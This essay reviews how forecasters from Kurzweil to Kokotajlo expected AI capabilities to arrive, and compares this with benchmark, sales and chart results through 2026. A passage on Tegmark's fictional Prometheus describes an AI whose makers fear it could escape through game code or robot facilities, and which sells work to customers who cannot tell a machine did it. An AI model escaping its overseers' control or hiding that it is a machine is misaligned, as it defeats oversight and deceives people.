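Kurzweil's *The age of spiritual machines* (1999) described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. He expected that by 2009 cars would steer themselves on specially equipped highways and telephones would translate conversations. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review of the book, explained that a caller would speak English and a friend would hear Japanese in the caller's own voice. By 2019, he expected automated driving to have spread to most roads. People would talk to computers in ordinary language, have automated personalities as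 teachers, companions and lovers, and take machine artists seriously.

In this account, Kurzweil has driving and language advance together and does not put art last, so he did not share the institutions' assumption. He wrongly expected roads to change as fast as software. In 2019, the year he was predicting, people still drove nearly all cars, and fluent chatbots and good image generators were about three years away.

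Kurzweil had one part of the sequence backwards, expecting computers to have read the world's literature by about 2030, ten years after people began to befriend them. Language models had to train on text before they could converse, so the reading came first. Kurzweil had no obvious reason to expect this in 1999, when chatbots were written by hand.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil began studying rates of technological change because he thought bad timing was a major reason technology businesses failed. He extrapolated the falling price of computing. Extrapolation can predict when a given amount of computing will be cheap, but not which tasks it will be enough for, so the order in which he expected capabilities to arrive depended on his judgment.

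*How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) reviews Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 subject by subject. Later, 34 volunteers graded his forecasts for 2019 and found them considerably less accurate. Counting correct predictions does not test whether capabilities arrived in the order he expected.

### Moravec's four generations of robots

In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, the first by about 2010 and the last by 2040. He expected physical work to come first and reasoning last.

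| Generation | Comparable animal | MIPS | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | Simple chores such as dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearsing a task in a simulated world before doing it |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | Abstract reasoning and generalization |

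Moravec derived these figures from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement in about a million patches of the image ten times a second, and a robot's vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000 MIPS. Moravec then scaled this up by the weight of the human brain relative to the retina's processing circuits:

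1,000 MIPS × (1,500 g ÷ 0.02 g) = 75 million MIPS

He rounded the result to 100 million MIPS. Reaching that from the lizard's 5,000 takes about 14 doublings of computing power. At two years per doubling, that is almost 29 years, which fits a timetable from 2010 to 2040.

Moravec's dates depended on the price of computing, and he changed them as his estimates and the available computers changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo program could build a powerful enough machine in about ten years. By the mid-1980s, he didn't expect an affordable one until 2020 or 2030. But he based the order on the sizes of animals' brains, and it would hold only if machines had to acquire a lizard's abilities before they could do anything distinctively human.

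In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) argued that reasoning programs already outperformed people in some narrow fields, but that their symbols meant nothing until a person interpreted them. A medical diagnosis program, for example, needed a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. A third-generation robot would have its own working model of objects and people. According to the slide *2030*, the fourth generation would then "abstract and reason from the world model".

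Language models departed from this path by learning to reason about objects and people from text, without first controlling a body. By 2026 they were proving new theorems, but the robot housekeeper that Moravec had expected around 2010 was still not in common use. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, asked where OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 fits among the lizard, mouse, monkey and human generations. It has no natural place there because it could write articles but could not do simple physical tasks such as dusting.

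#### A different order in 1998

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), published a year before *Rise of the Robots*, described nearly the opposite order. It compared human abilities to a landscape and computing to a rising flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The flood had already reached the foothills. In 1996, a program called EQP ran for five weeks on one computer and proved an algebraic conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years.

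The two forecasts are compatible if the landscape ranks separate skills and the timetable ranks what a single robot can do. For example, a program can prove theorems in one branch of algebra without being able to reason about a kitchen. The landscape was the better guide to mathematics, which the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected to come last. But Moravec wrongly expected machines to talk intelligently about any subject only once they had mastered the skills that the landscape ranked hardest.

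Moravec expected robots to learn much of what they knew from examples, including how to see and move. He described large computers at a factory training a program once, which the manufacturer could then copy into many robots. For abstract reasoning, though, he still expected robots to rely mainly on more sophisticated descendants of older programs, namely theorem provers and expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists.

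He also thought that nobody would use a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, and that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. That is reasonable for a robot that does one worker's job. But a language model in a data center can serve millions of people, so its developers can justify spending far more on computing than one worker's wages would cover.

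In 2000, Moravec came close to describing what happened. If computers soon automated most of people's informational needs, he wrote, construction, repair, cleaning and transport would "remain in human hands". But he expected robots to take over this work, and thought robotics might begin to overtake information technology commercially after about 2010.

### Tegmark's Omega Team

The most accurate sequence from before 2019 is in the fictional prologue to Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), in which the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a company, builds an AI called Prometheus. Nautilus reprinted the prologue as *The Last Invention of Man*.

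Prometheus begins on a Friday morning by programming better versions of itself. That night the team puts it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs such as transcribing recordings and describing web pages. It can do about half the kinds of task on offer. Every dollar spent on computing brings in more than two. The team doubles its money every eight hours until it is earning about $1 million a day and starts to run out of tasks.

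By Sunday night Prometheus has made an animated film that brings some of the team to tears. The team starts a media company, which earns more than $100 million a day within three months. Scientific research and better computer hardware follow. Robots come last, and over several years they "gradually replaced most of the workers" in manufacturing, transport, construction and farming.

Apart from the speed, this is close to the real order. Programming, writing and pictures come before physical work, and so does research. But much of the sequence is the order in which the characters decide to use and sell Prometheus's abilities, and Tegmark explains their reasons:

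- They make Prometheus good at programming because they believe that a machine able to improve itself will soon learn everything else.
- They choose Mechanical Turk because customers there cannot tell that a machine did the work.
- They prefer computer games to films at first, but a security specialist warns that Prometheus could escape through a game's code.
- They choose films because a film is valuable, needs no factory and is unlikely to help Prometheus escape.
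- They refuse to build robotic construction facilities that Prometheus could control, again because it might escape.

If the characters had been less cautious, games would have come before films, and robots might have come much sooner. *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, complains that the team "somehow knows how" to start self-improvement. Programming comes first because the plot requires it, and the story gives no independent reason to think it would be the easiest skill for a machine to learn.

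The career advice Tegmark gave his children in the same book is stronger evidence that he was not predicting this order. He told them to choose work that involves social intelligence, creativity or unpredictable surroundings. He called programmers, lawyers, scientists and artists "relatively safe bets", and thought that truck and taxi drivers would probably lose their jobs soon. He wrote that writers and filmmakers would not face serious competition from machines "anytime soon", though they would face plenty from other people.

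The two passages can be reconciled, because the advice is about the near future and the story is about what might happen after a machine learns to improve itself, whenever that might be. But if Tegmark had expected ordinary progress in AI to follow the story's order, he would not have recommended programming as safer than driving. He chose that order for the plot, and in his actual forecast he shared the institutions' assumption.

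The team in Tegmark's story sells digital products partly to avoid slow manufacturing, and real AI companies have the same advantage when they sell text and code. This is a good reason for software to spread before robots, but Tegmark did not use it in his career advice.

### Lee's charts and Altman's essay

Kai-Fu Lee, who had worked on AI before becoming an investor, drew two charts of job risk in *AI Superpowers* (2018), one for cognitive work and one for physical work. On both, jobs are safer the more they involve dealing with people. Creativity and strategy also protect cognitive jobs, while dexterity and unstructured surroundings protect physical ones. These factors are nearly the same as Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks.

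Lee's separate charts do not show whether an illustrator or a plumber is safer. In the text, however, he argued that AI would take over much office work before comparable physical work, because algorithms are easier to build and distribute than capable robots. This prediction, made before OpenAI's language model GPT-2 appeared in 2019, was right about office work in general, though Lee overestimated how much protection creativity would give.

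*AI 2041* (2021), by Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan, is a collection of ten stories with commentary, published after GPT-3 came out. All the stories are set around 2041, so they give no order of capabilities to score.

Altman predicted an order of arrival in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, published in March 2021, three months before the post about computer work and physical work. He expected computer programs to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Within the following decade or so, they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries.

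The first step happened when predicted. The later steps look less accurate, because people were using chatbots as companions well before 2026, and AI made new discoveries in mathematics that year. Altman had moved legal and medical work ahead of physical work but left discovery at the end, much as the researchers surveyed in 2023 put mathematics last.

### Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like"

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a forecast of the next five years written as a history. He described what seemed likely to happen in 2022, then described 2023 as if those events had happened, and so on for each later year.

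| Year | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but erratic; people dream of assistants that can shop online or build a website |
| 2023 | Excitement peaks, though most new applications do not work; self-driving cars still seem far off |
| 2024 | Some applications start to work; models write notes to themselves but easily lose the thread |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts; developers let models work for longer before answering |
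| 2026 | AI assistants do useful economic work |

Kokotajlo predicted the main sequence correctly. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had reasoned from technology that already existed. A model that predicts text well can become a chatbot with more training. A chatbot can write out intermediate steps to reach better answers, and several such systems can then divide up a job and check each other's work.

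Correctly predicting the order of these steps is less impressive than correctly predicting their dates, because each step builds on the one before. For example, developers needed chatbots before they could turn them into useful assistants. Events that could have happened in either order are a better test.

Kokotajlo correctly expected useful language software to arrive before self-driving cars. In his story's 2023, chatbots are already popular, while self-driving cars and drone deliveries "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". That was too pessimistic, since driverless taxis had reached some cities by then. He was less accurate about other physical work, as he expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. When Collier suggested that people with bold AI forecasts tend to underestimate how long physical projects take, Kokotajlo accepted the mistake about factories but pointed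 out that he had "also said no self-driving cars".

Kokotajlo's story predicted that AI would master the board game Diplomacy later than it did. Meta's program Cicero played it well in 2022, although Kokotajlo notes that its human opponents did not know they were playing against a machine. He had also expected training on games to turn chatbots into assistants, but according to his later account, developers trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead.

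The scenario gets the order most wrong on research. In its version of 2025, AI's ideas for making AI safe are mostly "plausible-sounding garbage", and in its 2026, AI makes no scientific discoveries. The scenario also barely mentions programming, apart from the hope in 2022 that an assistant could build a website. Kokotajlo foresaw that language models would become useful assistants, but not that mathematics and code would be among the first things they did very well.

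*Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post by Scott Alexander, says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions, including Diplomacy, the date of American limits on chip exports, and a wave of AI propaganda that failed to appear. These exceptions leave the broad order intact, though Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he had worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario.

### Before and after GPT-3

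Some authors may have predicted the order better than others because they wrote after GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out. Anyone writing after 2020 could see a computer produce a page of readable prose, which would make it natural to put language before physical work. The table shows the seven sequences that can be scored.

| Sequence | Published | Language and office work before driving, housework or factory work? |
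|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1999 | No, roughly together |
| Moravec's robot timetable | 1999 | No |
| Tegmark's career advice | 2017 | No |
| Tegmark's Omega Team | 2017 | Yes |
| Lee | 2018 | Partly |
| Altman | March 2021 | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | Yes |

Both sequences from after GPT-3 have the right order, compared with one of the five from before GPT-2. That fits the hypothesis, but seven cases are very few. If the three "yes" verdicts were assigned at random, both late sequences would get one with probability 3/7 × 2/6, or one in seven. Leaving out the Omega Team, because Tegmark chose its order for the plot, lowers the chance to one in fifteen. Keeping it and counting Lee as a "yes" raises the chance to two in seven.

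An author's field explains the order in a scenario less well than the date does. Moravec and Lee had both worked on AI but expected different orders, and Tegmark gave two opposite orders in one book. An author's work may still have mattered. Moravec built robots and expected robots first, while Altman ran a company that built language models and expected those first. But Kokotajlo reached an order similar to Altman's before he worked at OpenAI.

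The effect of a forecaster's method is harder to separate from the effect of the forecast's date. Kurzweil and Moravec extrapolated the price of computing, while Kokotajlo started from the best systems of the day and asked what developers would do next. In 2016, the same approach would have started from the Go program AlphaGo and might have led to a very different scenario. Kokotajlo's method probably worked as well as it did because GPT-3 already existed.

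GPT-3 was one change, but by 2021 self-driving cars had also missed many of their promised dates. Kokotajlo compared the excitement about chatbots in his story to "self-driving cars and drone delivery all over again". An author could have moved driving later because of those delays, without learning anything from language models.

In 2014 Altman said that no computer was close to handling cases that called for judgment or empathy, but in 2021 he expected programs to give medical advice within five years. The summary of a 2024 interview with Gwern describes GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence that larger models trained on more data would keep becoming more capable. People who saw GPT-3 that way had good reason to change the order they expected.

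Many other forecasters did not change their minds after GPT-3. The US National Intelligence Council used driving and diagnosis as its examples in the same month that Altman's essay appeared, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 kept much of their 2016 order. Altman and Kokotajlo both took language models as the starting point for the next few years, while the council still used the standard examples of the 2010s.

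The scenarios that became well known are also a sample biased toward the hypothesis. People still read Kokotajlo's largely because it turned out to be accurate, and they have less reason to reread 2021 scenarios that turned out wrong. He wrote it for a workshop on writing such scenarios, so any scenarios the other participants wrote would be a fairer sample of what people expected after GPT-3.

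## Writing, coding and creative work: how they arrived

Altman and Kokotajlo both wrote their 2021 forecasts after GPT-3 came out, but the turn began with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced that model on February 14, 2019. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs. It could also answer questions, summarize and translate a little, although nobody had trained it for those tasks.

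### Learning tasks by predicting words

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To avoid junk, the engineers took only pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts that other users rated well. Training had one aim, which was to make this quantity small:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*(*w*<sub>i</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>i−1</sub>)

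Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th word of a text, *p* is the probability the model assigned to that word given all the earlier ones, and *n* is the number of words. If the model assigned every word a probability of 1, *L* would be zero. Researchers often report e<sup>*L*</sup>, called *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about each word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words.

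The formula contains nothing about translation or summaries, but web text has many places where guessing well requires translating or summarizing. A news article may quote a French politician in French and then give the remark in English. A forum post may end with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a one-line summary. Training adjusts the numbers to improve the guesses, and in these places translating or summarizing improves them. OpenAI called such passages "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". A user could get a summary from the finished model by pasting in an article and typing "TL;DR:" after it.

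GPT-2 also made progress on the kind of sentence that had made language look like the last problem AI would solve. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of puzzles modeled on Terry Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators. GPT-2 got 70.7 percent of them right, up from the previous record of 63.7 percent. Guessing gives about 50 percent and people score above 92, so GPT-2 was roughly halfway between guessing and human performance. Another test, LAMBADA, involves predicting the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole passage. GPT-2 improved the best perplexity on it from 99 to 8.6, and OpenAI put the human figure at about 1 or 2.

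GPT-2's writing was unreliable. About half of its samples on popular subjects were reasonable, and those on technical subjects could be poor. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. It's fair to date the first readable machine prose on open subjects to 2019, though an editor would still have had to check every line.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

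In May 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had 175 billion adjustable numbers, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but had the same training objective.

GPT-3's main tests were *few-shot*, which means the tester puts a few solved examples before the question. The tester might write three English words with their French equivalents, then a fourth English word alone. Nobody retrains the model on these examples. The most likely continuation of the text is the French for the fourth word, so the model does the task by continuing the pattern. GPT-3 got about a third of three-digit additions right without examples and about 80 percent with them. On LAMBADA, its accuracy with examples was 86 percent, compared with GPT-2's 63 percent without any. When people tried to tell its short news articles from real ones, they were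 right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

These results changed what a forecaster should have expected, because one system could now attempt a new language task as soon as someone showed it what they wanted. Previously, each task had needed its own program or at least its own training data. GPT-3 still failed most five-digit additions, so it had not learned the general procedure for addition that children learn at school.

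### From prose to programs

GPT-3 could also write simple programs, though OpenAI had not set out to teach it to. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) then introduced Codex, a GPT model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. Like GPT-3, Codex was trained to predict the text that comes next. Programmers often write a description in English at the top of a piece of code, so the model can write a requested program by predicting what follows its description.

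To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 new problems, called HumanEval, because GitHub already contained answers to most existing ones. Each problem describes what a short program should do, and a solution counts only if it passes all of the problem's tests, of which there are about eight. The hardest problems are comparable to simple interview questions for programming jobs. Codex succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at adding 1 to every number in a list, but in only 17 percent of attempts at adding up the odd numbers in even positions.

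They measured success over *k* attempts by generating *n* programs for each problem, counting the number *c* that passed, and calculating

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* all fail. If 20 of 200 programs pass, the score is 10 percent for one attempt but 66 percent for ten.

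With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2 percent, but a programmer without ready-made tests would have to find the one good program among the hundred.

Codex, which started with GPT-3's knowledge of English, learned faster than a model trained on code from scratch but did no better in the end. Chen and colleagues had expected a benefit, and they suggest that the code dataset may have been so large that the head start stopped mattering. This result complicates the usual story that machines learned language first and then applied it to code. GPT-J, a model from another group with half as many parameters as Codex, solved 11.4 percent of the problems after training on general text of which 8 percent was code. The amount of code in the training data seems to have mattered more than fluency in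 English. Prediction error also fell in a regular way as Codex models grew, by about 26 percent for a model ten times larger.

In June 2021, a few days before the paper appeared, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant built on a version of Codex. Programmers were therefore using a language model in their work more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

### Pictures from noise

The image generators of 2022 needed a different kind of model. A picture has no natural first word, and the leading systems used *diffusion*, which produces the whole picture at once and improves it in steps. During training, engineers take a captioned picture *x*<sub>0</sub> and mix it with random noise ε:

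*x*<sub>t</sub> = √*a*<sub>t</sub> *x*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − *a*<sub>t</sub>) ε

The number *a*<sub>t</sub> falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises, so the picture is slightly grainy at small *t* and unrecognizable at large *t*. The network receives the noisy picture, the value of *t* and the caption, and estimates the noise. Engineers adjust its parameters to reduce the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the network estimates, and repeats this many times. The caption influences each estimate, so a picture that matches it gradually appears.

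In both diffusion and next-word prediction, engineers hide part of something that people made and train a network to restore it. Neither method requires anyone to state creative values in a program, which Frey and Osborne had seen as the main obstacle to automating creative work.

OpenAI's first DALL·E, announced in January 2021, made small and often crude pictures by predicting pieces of an image in order, much as GPT-3 predicts words. OpenAI presented DALL·E 2, which used diffusion, in April 2022. Evaluators who compared the two found the newer pictures more photorealistic 88.8 percent of the time and closer to the caption 71.7 percent of the time. The evaluation measured improvement over a weak predecessor and did not compare either system with a human illustrator. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which could run on a home computer with a good graphics card because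 it worked on a compressed version of the picture. The same month, a picture made with a third system, Midjourney, beat human competitors to win the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair, a minor venue for art.

By the end of 2018, image generators could already make convincing faces of people who didn't exist. The advance in 2022 let anyone turn a typed description of almost any scene into a usable illustration.

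### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, was a smaller technical advance than its reception suggests. A model trained only on web text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI had already corrected this by further training models to follow instructions. In tests it published in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Much of what the public noticed that November had therefore existed for a year or two and had become easy to use.

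GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI reported that it solved 67 percent of the HumanEval coding problems at the first attempt, up from 0 for GPT-3 less than three years before. On American high-school exams, it got the top mark in biology and art history but, unexpectedly, only 2 out of 5 on both English exams, which consist largely of essays about language and literature. Models in late 2026 are far better, but these scores are evidence against the idea that writing came first.

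### From completing code to doing software work

A HumanEval problem takes a few lines of code to solve, whereas most programming consists of changing large programs that other people wrote. In October 2023, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago introduced SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems reported by users of 12 Python projects. A model has to find the fault in the project's files and write a change that passes the project's tests. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved about 2 percent of the problems.

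Developers then turned chatbots into *agents*. The model writes a command, such as a request to search the files or run the tests, and an ordinary program carries it out and adds the output to the text. The model then writes the next command. It is still predicting text, but some of that text now has effects, and it can correct a mistake after seeing a test fail. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 80.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of the problems that human developers had checked for fairness. Later models have scored higher. The 80.9 percent is not strictly comparable with the earlier 2 percent, because the checking removed many badly specified problems, but progress over those two years was fast under any plausible correction.

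Anthropic stated in its October 2026 stock-market filing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) describes the figure as a share of the company's code, while LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) refers to Claude's own code. The figure covers the company's contributions in general, so it doesn't mean that Claude rebuilt itself.

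Anthropic sells this product and has a strong incentive to use it heavily, so its share is probably higher than at a typical employer. Writing code is also only part of the job. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. The two numbers measure different kinds of work, but the gap between them is roughly what you would expect if people still decide what most of the code should do.

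### Fiction in blind tests

Code passes or fails its tests. The closest equivalent for a story is to show it to readers without telling them who wrote it, and the results depend heavily on the readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier comparisons in which ordinary readers often preferred the machine's writing, in one case over poems by eminent authors such as Shakespeare, while literary experts consistently preferred work by professional writers.

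*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative test, which compared three AI models with 28 graduates of leading American writing programs. The writers and the models received the same instructions to write up to 450 words on a given subject in the style of a particular prize-winning author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, and no writer judged their own work. In a second round, the researchers *fine-tuned* ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each author.

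Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, and speak of six- to eightfold preferences for the human excerpts among experts in the first round. That sounds more lopsided than it was. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so if readers choose the AI excerpt with probability *p*, it equals

OR = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means experts chose the AI excerpt about 27 percent of the time. The first column of figures below comes from this conversion, and the second gives the researchers' published probabilities.

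| Readers and question | Chose AI, ordinary prompting | Chose AI, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

General readers slightly preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning, though they hardly agreed on which excerpts were good. Experts agreed much more, and they preferred the human writing before fine-tuning and the AI's afterward, apparently in part because fine-tuning removed clichés and other habits of chatbot prose. A leading detector flagged 97 percent of the ordinary AI excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model on an author and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81.

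This is strong evidence that AI can write a good page, but the test favored AI in two ways. It called for imitation, which is not what good writers do best and is very close to what a language model does in training. The excerpts were also too short to expose problems with plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models could not yet keep a narrative coherent and well made over thousands of words without human help, though they expected this to change. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already a year or more old.

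A later comparison, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), found less difference between human and AI writers. People rated stories by both on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing which were which. Only authenticity and elaboration showed a statistically significant difference, and the AI stories scored higher on both. With 11 comparisons, one or two such results could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that there was no clear difference. When a language model did the rating instead, it gave the AI stories much higher ratings, so claims about AI fiction that rely on AI judges deserve little weight.

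Sameness remains the best-documented weakness. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which used 1,389 very short stories from models at different stages of training, reports that the later stages that turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant also make its stories more predictable. Readers may not notice this in one story but probably will after reading 20 on the same subject. Blind tests of single pairs don't measure it.

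### The market for AI novels

Sales offer a different test, because buyers choose whole books and pay for them. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels that Amazon sold between 2023 and 2026 (*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, 2026). The detector attributed more than 25 percent of the text to AI in a fifth of the books. None of the books included a statement about whether they contained AI-generated text.

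Books with that much AI text were 20 percent of the titles but 12.1 percent of sales, measured from before release to 90 days after it. Books with no detected AI text were 62.9 percent of the titles and 71.7 percent of sales. An average book in the first group therefore sold about half as many copies as an average book in the second. Books in the first group held only 10 percent of the places among the best-selling 5 percent.

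But the AI books' share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 on 80,431 sales, an excellent result for any self-published novel, though the detector can't show who devised the plot or how much a person rewrote. Volume explains some of the success. One author reportedly released more than 200 romances in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or some 250 per book. The high-earning AI books also contained more rare phrases found in a handful of existing books. Chakrabarty and colleagues saw no such pattern in books without AI text, so the best-selling AI prose may also be the most derivative.

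The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller around 2049. Self-published AI romances don't meet that milestone, but they make the date look much too late.

### Songs

In 2025, listeners already had trouble telling AI-generated music from human music. For *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played pairs of songs to 308 people. One song in each pair came from independent musicians and the other from users of Suno, a service launched in 2023 that turns a written description into a finished recording. When the songs were paired at random, people who picked one as AI-generated were right 53 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar, they were right 66 percent of the time, perhaps because a close comparison makes an odd vocal easier to hear. Both figures overstate how well listeners did,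 because they leave out the 43 percent of answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell.

In *Melody or Machine* (2025), people voted blind on which of two songs sounded more realistic, and several AI systems ranked above human musicians. Sounding realistic is a modest standard for a song, and neither study tested whether anyone would want to hear the songs again.

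"Rubberz," a single by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, had reached No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100 by early August 2026. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) called it the first AI-generated hit on that chart, and also "genuinely terrible". The rapper and the producer had denied using AI, but a co-founder of the music generator Treblo appeared to confirm that the song was made with it. Such denials make the first AI hit hard to date. Catlin (2026), in *One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI*, describes an artist who admitted using AI only after months of telling fans otherwise.

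On November 13, a rock ballad called "The Adult I Dreamed Of" went to No. 1 on Melon, South Korea's most closely watched chart, and stayed there for more than a week. According to *AI music tops local chart* (Pyo, 2026), two professional songwriters came up with the idea and wrote the lyrics. Suno generated the melody, arrangement and voice, and the songwriters then refined the tune and chords and corrected the voice's unnatural Korean pronunciation. The song had no established fans or television promotion, so its success is hard to attribute to marketing. By some standards this is outstanding work, although listeners in their 30s and 40s responded especially to the human-written lyrics.

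### Whether creative work came before coding

Altman's 2022 version of the reversal has creative work first, then other mental work, then physical work. The dates support only part of it.

| Date | Prose | Code | Pictures and music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 writes a coherent page, on a good try | | |
| 2020 | Readers barely distinguish GPT-3's short news articles from real ones | GPT-3 writes very simple programs | |
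| 2021 | | Codex solves 28.8% of HumanEval; Copilot preview | First DALL·E, often crude |
| 2022 | ChatGPT | | DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion |
| 2023 | GPT-4 gets 2 out of 5 in English exams | GPT-4 solves 67% of HumanEval; Claude 2 solves 2% of SWE-bench | Suno launches |
| 2025 | Experts prefer fine-tuned AI's short excerpts | Claude Opus 4.5 solves 81% of SWE-bench Verified | Listeners can't pick out AI songs in random pairs |
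| 2026 | AI-heavy novels reach about 20% of sales in a sample of self-published fiction | Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions | AI-assisted song tops the Korean chart |

AI produced competent prose first, then code and pictures within about a year of each other, and songs last. In 2022, AI was a serious competitor to working illustrators, but for programmers it could complete lines of code and not take over an assignment. People who say that creative work came first are probably making this comparison.

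Coding started slightly behind fiction but reached a professional level first, overtaking it sometime between 2023 and 2025. By late 2025, agents could fix most of the reported faults in a set of real software projects. The equivalent in fiction would be a good novel written with little human help, and there is no sign of one in the blind tests or the sales figures. The claim that creative work came first holds for illustration but not for novels. It is more defensible to say that creative work and programming arrived together, though most institutions had expected both to come late.

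### Who saw the turn

OpenAI made a good forecast in its 2019 announcement. It predicted that the same method would keep improving with more data and computing, and listed writing assistants and more capable chatbots, but not programming, among the likely uses. OpenAI thanked Kai-Fu Lee, among others, for comments on the draft. Lee had already predicted in his 2018 book that much office work would be automated before comparable physical work.

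On June 13, 2021, Altman predicted in a post that computer work would get cheaper before physical work. The prediction seems less prescient given the history of Codex. OpenAI had collected the training data in May 2020, and the preview of Copilot appeared 16 days after the post, so Altman almost certainly knew what Codex could do. He still deserves credit for drawing a conclusion about the whole economy from one unfinished product, but he was partly describing what he had seen.

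Kokotajlo worked elsewhere and had only the public evidence, but that included the Codex paper, published a month before his scenario. His neglect of programming is therefore harder to excuse than his other misses.

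## Driving and household robots: forecasts and results

In September 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people could ride in self-driving cars within five years. Carmakers, taxi companies and analysts made similar forecasts for the rest of the decade. Most gave a date, so driving forecasts are the easiest to check of those for physical tasks. There were fewer dated forecasts for housework, but engineers have been teaching robots to fold laundry since at least 2010.

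### What companies promised

| Forecaster | Wording | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people can experience it | 2017 | Google's successor company, Waymo, drove selected families near Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel |
| Nissan, 2013 | "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by the year 2020" | 2020 | Nissan sold systems that helped an attentive driver |
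| Ford, 2016 | "fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021" | 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI still used safety drivers, and it closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving fleets will provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 2021 | People drove nearly all Lyft rides, and Lyft sold its self-driving division |
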